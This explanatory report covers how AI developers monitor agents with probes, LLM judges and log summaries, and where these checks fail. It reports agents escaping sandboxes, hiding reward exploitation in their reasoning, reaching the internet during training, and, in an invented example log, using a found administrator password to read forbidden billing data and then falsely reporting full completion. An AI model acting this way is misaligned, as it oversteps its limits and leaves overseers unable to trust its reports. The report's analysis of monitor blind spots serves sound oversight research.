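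The same saving is possible without access to activations. LASER, a method announced on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating. A logistic classifier turns a weighted sum into a probability. In LASER it works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and it takes little enough compute to run over an enormous collection. The reasoning models can then read a much smaller selection.

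### OpenAI's monitoring in March and October 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI described a fairly simple system for monitoring its standard internal use of coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking read each agent's interactions after the session ended, including its tool calls and private reasoning. It looked for behaviour that went against the user's intentions or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. In the cost formula, this system has two layers, a strong and fairly expensive judge that reads everything and then a human reviewer.

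By October the company had added cheaper checks before that judge and more expensive ones after it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit gives the most complete press account of how they work.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has tuned to catch as many concerning cases as possible, even if that means more false alarms. The system also sends on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains that OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect previously unseen forms of misbehaviour.

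Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

When this reviewer flags something, Layer 2 passes the case to an investigating agent. A long-running agent may fill its context window several times, summarising its earlier work each time to make room. The investigator can read the transcripts from all of these windows. It can also check what an evaluation was for and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses security investigators for incidents that may need an immediate response, such as an agent escaping from its test environment. Separate alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves study even if it poses no immediate danger.

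Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It compares the transcript with outside evidence, such as network logs and records of earlier incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. It can therefore catch things that the transcript doesn't show, such as a network connection that the agent never mentioned. For other work, a Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

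High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the affected work automatically. But according to Diario TI's comparison of the three laboratories, alerts reach people only during working hours unless they concern the training of the most advanced models, and OpenAI has switched alerts off for internal Codex traffic.

Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models skip the probes, the cheap first layer of review, and go straight to the model reviewer. For that traffic, OpenAI gives up the main saving of layered review and has a language model read everything, as it did in March. It also pays for repeated readings, since the reviewer checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards a maximum interval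 of 30 minutes between checks. This is fairly good evidence against the premise that such reading costs too much, at least for a very rich company and the traffic it is most worried about.

Coverage has also grown. OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported monitoring in most internal and external settings where people use its most advanced models. Customers get a reduced version that does not routinely send their flagged cases to OpenAI's staff, partly for privacy. Where the software allows, it can pause the conversation and show the user what happened.

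OpenAI tested the October system by replaying the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The July test ran without such monitors, so the attack is better evidence of where OpenAI had chosen to use its judges than of how well they work. OpenAI reconstructed the attack itself, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. The monitors' designers also already knew about the incident.

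A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. These figures are also OpenAI's own, and one success can't establish what share of incidents the monitors catch, because no one knows how many others they missed.

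OpenAI runs the monitoring alongside training, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation. When a monitor flags a sample, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data, so the monitor alone does nothing to train the behaviour away. OpenAI does this because it has seen agents keep exploiting faults in their rewards while hiding this in their reasoning, and it doesn't want to reward a model for deceiving its monitors.

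#### Estimating what the probes miss

The random 5% sample of unflagged trajectories lets OpenAI estimate the recall of its first layer, the probes. Suppose the probes leave a million trajectories unflagged. The model reviewer receives a random 50,000 of them, and it and the later layers confirm that four are bad. That gives an estimate of 4 ÷ 0.05, or 80 missed cases in all the unflagged traffic. If the probes also flagged 320 trajectories that turned out to be bad, their estimated recall would be 320 out of 400, or 80%.

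The estimate is based on only four cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the number missed is wide, from about 22 to 205. That corresponds to a recall of between 61% and 94% for the probes. OpenAI could narrow the range by sampling more or by combining results from several months.

The sample lets the developer measure how well the first layer works, which it could not otherwise do from live traffic. The sample catches very few additional bad cases. If the probes have a recall of 95%, passing on 5% of what they don't flag raises the share of bad cases that reach the second layer from 95% to 95.25%. It is also fairly expensive. In the earlier example, in which the first layer flagged 5% of a million trajectories, a 5% sample of the rest would send the second layer another 47,500 cases and almost double its bill.

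As with human readers, the estimate needs a correction for bad cases that the reviewer fails to recognise. If the later layers recognise 90% of the bad cases in the sample, the estimate rises from 80 misses to about 89. No correction is possible for a kind of misbehaviour that neither the probes nor the reviewer can recognise, because it adds nothing to the count. It would have to be found another way. OpenAI's post has sections on audits of current traffic, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors.

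Very rare failures take a long time to appear in the sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that detecting rare failures may require prolonged observation. Suppose the probes never react to a new fault that occurs once in a million trajectories, and the system handles ten million a month. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the month's ten cases. That chance would take about six months to reach 95%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the fault.

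## How judges go wrong

An LLM judge can invent evidence, miss evidence that is there, err in the same direction in case after case, or change its answer when someone rewords the question. People often call any wrong verdict a hallucination, but the term fits only the first of these faults. The four faults need different remedies, and a change that reduces one can make another worse.

All four could occur in the postage example, in which a coding agent deleted a failing test and then reported that all tests passed:

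| Fault | A wrong verdict on the postage run |
|---|---|
| Inventing evidence | The judge reports that the agent disabled a second test in message 4, which contains only an edit to the program |
| Missing evidence | The judge reports that the agent changed no tests, although message 6 records the deletion |
| Systematic bias | The judge accepts the closing report because it is long and confident, and does the same in other runs |
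| Instability | The judge answers "yes" to "Did the agent remove any test?" and also to "Are all the original tests still there?" |

### Inventing evidence and missing it

Any fault that a judge reports in an error-free answer must be false, so such answers can show how often a judge invents errors. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran this test on RAGTruth, a public collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages and in which people had already marked the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each answer three times, and a complaint counted if it appeared in any of the three readings, which inflates the totals. The judge made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer when it had the correct passages and 20.9 when it had passages from another question.

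The second figure overstates how much the judge invents, because a judge given the wrong passages may be right that they don't support the answer. The 7.5 figure is a fairer measure. In a related test, Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and told the judge to cite one for every complaint. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors as before. A short program can also confirm that a cited message exists, but a person or another model still has to decide whether it supports the complaint.

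Code is a good test of whether judges miss evidence, because running it shows whether it works. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a description of what a function should do and a function that attempted it, and asked whether the function was correct. They compared the models' verdicts on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions with the results of automated tests. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, but it accepted half of the faulty functions as correct.

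GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, and current models are much better at programming, so the figure is weak evidence of how many faults they would miss. The judges also could not run the code. *Agent-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey, covers newer judges that use explicit checking steps, and such a judge could run the function instead of guessing what it does.

### What a judge misses without the source

A judge cannot detect some errors from the output alone. In one RAGTruth case, a user asked what it usually costs to add a storey to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also had the passages, the same judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

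Kumar and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving judges the same output with and without its source. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last of these costs about 17 times as much as the first per token read and 10 times as much per token written. In one test the judges decided whether a source supported each of 1,100 claims, and in another they located errors in RAGTruth answers. The table gives the range across the three judges:

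| Test and measure | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (balanced accuracy) | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| Locating errors (F1) | 0.185 to 0.217 | 0.336 to 0.476 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound cases that the judge does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. F1 combines recall and precision into a score between 0 and 1. On both tests, every judge without the source did worse than every judge with it.

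The more expensive judge could not close the gap because its input lacked the necessary information. If the passages about the house had contained no prices, the same reply from the assistant would have been correct. A judge that sees only the reply cannot tell these two cases apart, so if it always gives the same verdict, it must be wrong in one of them. A stronger model may know roughly what building work costs, but it cannot know what the three passages contained. Three judges are too few to show that general knowledge never helps, but the argument about missing information does not depend on which model is the judge.

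Giving the judge the source helped mainly by preventing false alarms. In the test on claims, the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 43% to 15%. On a set of news summaries, the judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it. With the article, it also found slightly fewer of the real errors.

It is less certain whether the source helps a judge find more errors, because the result depends on how the judge's complaints are scored. In a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, the judge found 366 without the source and 514 with it when a small language model decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error. Under a stricter rule, which looked for overlap with the quoted text, the judge found 95% without the source and 92% with it.

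A judge apparently does not need the whole source. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. Its recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 when it had the full text. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, enough to miss the target the researchers had set in advance. When the judge had everything except those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled. This is probably because a factual claim usually depends on only one or two sentences in the source.

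This was a single run on 166 answers, and the saving may not carry over to agents. The evidence that an agent broke a rule may be split between a permission granted at step 3 and a command issued at step 40, neither of which looks important alone. Choosing the relevant tenth of such a record could be as hard as judging the whole record.

Catching errors may not require a more capable general-purpose model. In one RAGTruth test, a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another found 92.7% of the marked errors when its results were arranged in a graph of claims and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 91.5% and raised more false alarms. But when summaries reworded their sources, the small model wrongly flagged 92% of the correct ones.

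The source also barely improved verdicts on long documents, and it reduced the share of errors found by 7 to 11 percentage points in two sets of translations out of English. Kumar and colleagues work for a company, Hosho, and no person checked the scoring. They tested 81 predictions, and 32 met the targets set beforehand. The results in the table are among the more reliable, because they use existing human labels and a published scoring rule instead of another model's verdicts.

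A judge reviewing an agent's work may lack a source it needs, such as the company's security policy, the list of permissions, or a network log. *Agent-as-a-Judge* defines an ordinary judge as a function that turns an output and a supplied context into a verdict. Whoever builds the judge must therefore decide in advance what context it will need. Layer 3 of OpenAI's system supplies some of this context by comparing transcripts with network logs.

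#### When a model acts on the verdict

False complaints do more damage when another model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had two small models write 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements such as a word limit. The models then revised their responses, with or without a judge's criticism, and a program counted how many requirements each revision met. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. Revisions met 70% when the judge had seen the response but not the instruction, and 87% when there was no criticism. After feedback from the judge that hadn't seen the instruction, the models fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that their original responses had met.

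A judge given the user's request without its detailed requirements did nearly as much harm as one given no instruction at all. Withholding the whole instruction is an extreme test, but a developer could realistically omit the requirements by mistake if they are in a separate system prompt. Refinement loops like those in *DTScribe* depend on the judge having the material the output is supposed to follow.

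#### The Polish legal exam

A judge may also lack expertise. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. The practical part required each model to write a legal judgment on an unfamiliar case. The official examiners marked the papers by their usual standards, and none of the models passed.

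The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the written work on eight criteria drawn from the committee's own documents. Sixty of the 100 points were for using the right legal provisions and connecting the facts to a conclusion, and five were for vocabulary, clarity and general style. GPT-4o's marks still often differed from the committee's, so a detailed rubric written by experts was not enough for GPT-4o to reproduce their judgment.

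The study covered very few papers and one judge, GPT-4o, which is now an old model. It also does not distinguish errors caused by poor legal reasoning from errors caused by missing material. In the workflow Karp and colleagues describe, GPT-4o received the marking instructions and the candidate's text. If it had no copy of the statutes, it had to check the citations from memory.

### Bias and changing answers

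A biased judge's errors tend in one direction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) lists several biases that earlier researchers had found. Models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models. They prefer long answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality, and the order of the options affects their choice. A developer can test for this last bias by showing the judge the same two answers twice, swapping them the second time. If the judge chooses whichever comes first both times, it is choosing by order rather than quality.

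Judges can favor models that share their mistakes, which is especially a problem when judging new models. Suppose a judge marks multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own, and 84% of its own answers are right. A model that gives the same answers, including the mistakes, scores 100%, while a model that gets everything right scores 84%, because the judge marks it wrong on every question the judge would have missed.

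Dorner and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, which had that accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They simulated better versions of another model, Claude Sonnet, by correcting some of its wrong answers. Ranking these versions by their agreement with GPT-4 badly distorted the true order. Using Llama 3 70B as the judge, which was right 79% of the time, also scrambled the ranking of ten real models.

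Reference material given to the judge alongside the output can also bias it. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge of the news summaries a correct human-written summary as well as the article, its false alarm rate on correct sentences rose from 31% to 70%. The researchers think the judge compared the two summaries and flagged anything the human writer had left out, even when the article supported it. On questions with only one right answer, however, a reference answer improved the judge's verdicts.

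Unlike bias, instability causes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *Relative Bias* (2025) notes that paraphrasing a judge's prompt, changing the formatting or reordering the material can alter the result. Even an identical prompt may produce different verdicts, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studied a judge that compared items in pairs to find the best ones. For 43% of the pairs, the judge's chance of preferring a given item was between 20% and 80%, so a single verdict on one of those pairs was not very reliable.

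Total scores can be steadier than individual verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that repeating an unchanged set of tests typically moved the result by no more than one case, though it used models from a single family and did not measure the variation systematically. A developer can therefore tolerate a good deal of instability when measuring a model's average quality, but not when deciding whether a particular run was a break-in.

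The wording of the question can affect a judge's verdicts more than chance does. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged 55% of satisfied requirements when asked whether a response was good, and 41% when asked whether it satisfied every requirement in the instruction. Changing the judge can also affect the results. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warned in 2023 that a new judge model would probably change absolute scores more than it would change choices between two answers. If a developer replaces the judge in June, a fall in scores between May and July may be due to the new judge rather than any change in the agents.

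Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random variation but not bias, because it makes the judge's usual answer more likely whether or not that answer is correct. If the judge gets a case right 70% of the time, the majority of three independent verdicts is right 78% of the time, but if it gets the case right 30% of the time, the majority is right 22% of the time.

In the study of paired comparisons, choosing pairs more cleverly raised the share of the best items found only from 0.50 to 0.51 when the analysis ignored the judge's bias. Correcting for the bias made a cheap judge better value than a leading model at most levels of recall, but the leading model could find all of the best items for about 42 cents.

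#### Choosing among several judges

A developer can also use different models as judges, hoping they will make different mistakes. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025) developed a way to choose a new jury of models for every item. Ten models and human experts scored the same set of summaries and answers based on retrieved documents. For each judge, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from features such as length, readability and topic whether the judge's score would be close to the expert's.

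For a new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability. If two judges had predicted reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, so scores of 2 and 4 would average 2.8. Li and colleagues report that these juries' rankings of texts matched the experts' rankings more closely than those of any single judge or fixed jury. Juries of about five to eight worked best, and larger ones did slightly worse.

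Using five to eight judges multiplies the amount of reading, and the classifiers need human scores for training. Li and colleagues also drew their test texts from the same datasets as their training texts. The classifiers may be much less useful for a new kind of misbehaviour that no expert has scored yet. A jury also cannot make up for material that none of its judges has.

### When almost every case is harmless

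Even a judge with much better accuracy than most of these can overwhelm the people who check its flags. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million runs, of which 100 are bad. The judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 marks a real case. At 45 minutes each, the low end of OpenAI's range, reviewing every flag would take about 75,000 hours, or nearly 38 years for one full-time employee. Reviewers would probably also miss some of the 90 real cases, because people get worse at spotting things they rarely see.

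The false-alarm rate determines nearly all of this checking work. Raising recall to 100% would add ten flags, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 50,000. Half of the flags would be real only if the judge wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless run in 111,000. Kumar and colleagues measured a 15% false-alarm rate on supported claims. At that rate, the judge would raise 1.5 million false flags, which would take more than 1.1 million hours to check. Judging a run is a different task from judging a single claim, so a real system could do better or worse.

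The developer can raise the judge's threshold so that it flags only the clearest cases. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01% but reduces recall to 50%. The flags would then take less than 800 hours to check, but the judge would miss half of the bad runs.

A second judge can re-examine the flags, as in layered review. If it had the same error rates as the first judge and its mistakes were independent, 81 real cases and about 1,000 false ones would remain, which would take people 811 hours to check. But the same harmless runs may well mislead both judges. If the second judge also flagged 20% of the false alarms, people would still have about 15,000 hours of checking to do.

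### Correcting the total

Even when an LLM judge makes mistakes, a developer who knows its error rates can still use it to measure how common a fault is. Simple algebra can remove the effect of those errors from the total.

Let *x* be the true share of bad runs, *r* the judge's recall and *a* its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share *r* of the bad runs and a share *a* of the harmless ones, so the flagged share *F* is

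*F* = *x* × *r* + (1 − *x*) × *a*

Multiplying out the bracket gives *F* − *a* = *x* × (*r* − *a*), and therefore

*x* = (*F* − *a*) / (*r* − *a*)

Suppose a judge with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 12% of 100,000 runs. The corrected estimate of the share of runs that have the problem is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 9.3%. This correction works for any judge whose recall is higher than its false-alarm rate, but the estimate becomes less precise as the two rates get closer. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

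The correction estimates how many runs are bad but does not identify them. Of the 12,000 flagged runs in the example, about 7,500 are bad and 4,500 are harmless, and the judge has missed another 1,900 bad ones. The formula puts the total number of bad runs at 9,300 but leaves each run's label unchanged. A developer could use it to check whether a new version of an agent misbehaves less than the old one, but OpenAI could not use it to work out which organisations to notify.

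The error rates also have to be right for the runs being judged. A false-alarm rate measured on customer conversations may be quite wrong for coding agents. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge's performance can vary across the data. Its method builds recall and the false-alarm rate into the estimate, and can use separate rates for different parts of the data.

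When faults are very rare, even a tiny error in the measured false-alarm rate ruins the estimate. In the case of 10 million runs, 100 of them bad, the formula gives the correct total if the false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. If the developer uses 1% but the true rate is 1.01%, the estimate rises to about 1,200, and if the true rate is 0.99%, it falls to about minus 1,000. To measure the rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to check about 3.8 million harmless runs.

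#### Using a small set of human labels

A developer who does not know the judge's error rates can correct the average directly by having people label a random sample of the runs and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts on the same runs. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

Suppose people examine 500 runs and find 45 bad ones (9%), while the judge flags 58 (11.6%). The judge's figure is 2.6 percentage points too high in this sample. If it flags 12% of the other runs, subtracting 2.6 points gives a corrected estimate of 9.4%. On average, this removes the judge's bias, whatever caused it, because the same bias affects the sample and the other runs.

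The judge's verdicts also make the estimate more precise. An estimate from the 500 human labels alone has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. Adding the judge's verdicts on a very large number of other runs, weighted optimally, reduces the margin to about 1.9 points. Without a judge, people would have to label about 900 runs to match that. If the verdicts are weighted badly, a poor judge would make the estimate worse than one from the human labels alone.

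Checking a judge against labels assumes that the labels are correct. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored only 15 of the 54 sets of code used to check the judge. A model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39, so the reported agreement was largely between models.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels, no matter how many cheap verdicts it produces. This limit applies to the models that developers most want to evaluate.

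The proof has two steps. It first shows that the saving depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. If *ρ* is that correlation, adding the judge is at best equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

It then shows that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model, so the multiplier is at most two.

An example helps to explain the limit. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 of the answers. Both are then 90% accurate. How useful the judge is depends on which answers it gets wrong:

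| The judge's 100 mistakes | *ρ*² | What 1,000 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects 100 correct answers and catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 1,800 |
| It rejects 50 correct answers and accepts 50 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1,250 |
| It accepts every answer | None | 1,000 |

Even in the best of these cases, half of the answers the judge rejects are correct. Because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, its verdicts leave much doubt about which of the model's answers are wrong. As the judge and the model both near 100% accuracy, the best-case multiplier approaches two.

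The last row also shows why high agreement with people is weak evidence that a judge is useful. A judge that accepts everything agrees with the correct verdicts 90% of the time. In the case of 10 million runs, a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of them. Dorner and colleagues also show that if we know only that a judge's agreement rate is 85%, it is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only when they differ by more than 30 percentage points.

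#### The assumptions and the replies

The theorem applies to binary verdicts, such as right or wrong, and to unbiased estimates. It assumes that people label cases chosen uniformly at random and that the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. Dorner and colleagues treat the two accuracies as comparable because they have in mind tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

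The result also covers judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference rather than every possible method. In the experiments, judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts multiplied the effective number of labels by less than two, and often by much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave probabilities, the multiplier slightly exceeded two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

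A judge can be more accurate than the model it judges, because checking can be easier than doing. A judge with the source document may catch an error that the writer made from memory, and a judge that can run a program doesn't need to be a better programmer than its author. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the model, the theorem's limit rises to 2/*ε*, so a judge that made a quarter as many mistakes could make each human label worth up to eight. That could greatly reduce the number of human labels needed, but the developer would first need evidence that the judge is that accurate.

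Another reply is to stop choosing the labelled cases uniformly. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers a developer checking whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. People label only cases where the two versions differ, because the rest cannot change the comparison. If the versions differ on 500 of 10,000 cases, the other 9,500 need no labels. An LLM judge can direct people to the most suspicious differences, as long as every difference keeps some minimum chance of selection. The guarantee then holds even if the judge is biased, though a bad judge wastes labels. The method does not measure how often either version fails.

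Dorner and colleagues discuss a more general approach, in which the developer divides the cases into groups and samples each group separately. In their tests, using the judge's verdicts still rarely more than doubled the value of the labels compared with ordinary sampling from the same groups. That comparison excludes the gain from using the judge to form the groups, which can be considerable when bad cases are rare.

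The theorem applies to the 10 million runs because the judge's accuracy, about 99%, is lower than the share of runs that are harmless, 99.999%. Here *ρ*² is about 0.0008, so with uniform sampling the judge would save about eight human labels in every 10,000. A uniform sample of 10,000 runs would probably contain no bad runs.

If people instead checked a random 10,000 of the 100,000 runs the judge flagged, they would expect to find about nine bad ones. If they found nine, they could estimate that about 90 of the flagged runs were bad, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 170. Checking the sample would take 7,500 hours, a tenth of the time needed to check every flag. The ten bad runs that the judge missed would still be among the 9.9 million unflagged ones. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged runs would have about a 1% chance of including any of the ten.

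## What summaries of logs leave out or make up

A judge gives a verdict on a run, whereas a summary gives an account of it, and people who read only the summary know nothing else about the run. The account may contain an unsupported statement (a hallucination), omit something important, or include the important facts but give a misleading impression of them. A short invented log shows the difference:

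| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manager asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records and to leave the billing data alone |
| 2 | The agent finds 212 pairs of duplicates and merges 209 of them |
| 3 | The agent tries to open the billing data, and the database refuses |
| 4 | The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file |
| 5 | The agent uses the password to read 40 billing records, then merges the last three pairs |
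| 6 | The agent reports that it has merged all 212 pairs |

Each of these summaries has a different fault:

| Fault | Summary |
|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | The agent merged 212 pairs of records. For three doubtful pairs it asked to see the billing data, and the manager approved. |
| Omission | The agent found 212 pairs of duplicate records, merged them all and reported the result. |
| Misleading emphasis | The agent merged 212 pairs of records with great care. It even checked three doubtful pairs against billing records, using a password from the project's settings. |

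The first summary includes an approval that the manager never gave. The second leaves out the billing data. The actions in the third all took place, but the wording makes a breach of the manager's instructions look like diligence.

Omission is the most dangerous of these faults for oversight, because nothing in the summary shows that something is missing. A suspicious reader of the first summary could look for the manager's approval and not find it, and a careful reader of the third might ask why the agent needed a password. The second summary doesn't mention that the agent touched the billing data, but everything it does say is true, so checking each statement against the log would only make the reader trust it more.

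Errors in summaries are more dangerous when people use the summaries to decide which logs to open. A reviewer who opens a log because of an invented offence wastes some time before finding the mistake, but when the summariser omits a real offence, nobody opens the log and the offence goes unnoticed.

### What compression does to a single event

In the Diplomacy study by Yan and colleagues, each batch summary covered 36 trajectories totaling 1.8 million tokens, 180 times the summary's length. The first stage cut each trajectory to a fifth of its length, which leaves room for most of what happened. The second stage condensed the 36 resulting summaries to a thirty-sixth of their combined length, leaving an average of 278 tokens, or about 200 words, for each game of ten phases and seven players.

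Suppose each stage keeps a particular detail with probability *r*. The detail is in the first summary with probability *r*. The second stage can keep it only if the first did, so it survives both with probability *r* × *r*, and it survives *k* stages with probability *r*ᵏ:

| Chance of surviving each stage | One stage | Two stages | Three stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% |
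| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |

The probabilities still multiply if the stages keep different shares of events. The second Diplomacy stage had to discard far more than the first, so suppose that the first keeps 90% of unusual events and the second keeps 20%. (These rates are invented because Yan and colleagues did not measure them.) An event that happens in only one of the summarised games then has an 18% chance of reaching the batch summary. The researchers summarised only 36 of the 128 games in each batch, so an event in a randomly chosen game has about a 5% chance.

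Repeated behaviour is much more likely to reach the batch summary. If the same behaviour occurs in 20 of the 36 games and each instance independently has an 18% chance of reaching the summary, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.82²⁰, or 98%. The instances are not really independent, because one model writes the whole batch summary at once. But this probably makes common behaviour even more likely to be included, since it appears repeatedly in the model's input.

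The prompts also favoured repeated behaviour. The second-stage prompt listed "Common Patterns" first and also included novel strategies, but not isolated incidents. The first-stage prompt required the exact text of every successful message and diary entry, so the model could leave out failed attempts. The paper describes this first-stage prompt as emphasising anomalous behaviour, but the published version of the prompt does not mention anomalies.

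Extra stages make unsupported statements harder to catch. The model that writes the batch summary sees only the 36 shorter summaries and cannot check them against the games. If each had a 5% chance of containing an invented event, there would be an 84% chance that at least one did. The second stage would probably drop most inventions that appear in only one summary, as it does with most facts that appear in only one, but the model might keep an especially striking invention as a "novel strategy".

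### How often summaries go wrong

Much of the earlier evidence comes from summaries of books. In 2024, BooookScore, which Yan and colleagues cite as a precedent for their method, studied the coherence of book summaries, and FABLES studied their faithfulness and choice of content. Both tested models that are well out of date. A novel also has a plot to guide the summariser, which an agent's log may lack.

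More recent evidence about omissions comes from medicine, where AI systems now write many doctors' notes from recordings of consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three human audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in such notes. To test whether LLM judges could detect omissions, the researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. The judge was given the transcript of the consultation and scored each note.

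The researchers tested eight judge designs. The judges scored notes with added or altered facts below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs. They scored notes with missing facts below the correct one in only 50% to 63% of pairs, when chance would give 50%. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none of the designs flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes.

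The study is about medical notes, which are much shorter than most agents' logs, and its lead author works for a company, Composo. But an earlier test outside medicine, AbsenceBench, found a similar weakness. Models compared an original document with an edited copy. Their F1 scores for finding insertions were between 86% and 99.5%, depending on the subject, and fell by an average of 57% when they had to find deletions. The AbsenceBench paper suggests that this is because language models attend to tokens in their input, and a deletion leaves no token to attend to. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

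Leaving a fact out of a summary is a fault only if the fact mattered, and models disagree about what matters. When two leading models graded the importance of the same medical details, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two models from different developers reached 0.66. A developer who asks for "the important events" without defining them may get a different selection from each model.

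#### Summaries that agents write for themselves

Agents also summarise their own logs when their context windows fill up, and the summary usually replaces most of the history. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) tested whether these summaries contain made-up rules or permissions. Two fairly small open models did record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. A simple program flagged suspicious summaries, and two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 checked them against the ledger.

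On tasks held back for testing, the AI checkers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's. They confirmed a false permission in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. In one case, an agent's summary treated an approval as still valid although the approver had withdrawn it two steps after giving it. The true rates may be higher, because nobody read the summaries the program didn't flag. Chu also reread 60 items and accepted 12 that the AI checkers had not confirmed.

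False permissions seem to affect what agents do next. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler and restarted agents from the same point, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. This evidence is only suggestive, because Chu decided to pool these runs after seeing the results, and the fall was smaller in a later set, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. In a planned test, removing invented restrictions had no significant effect on how many confirmations agents asked for.

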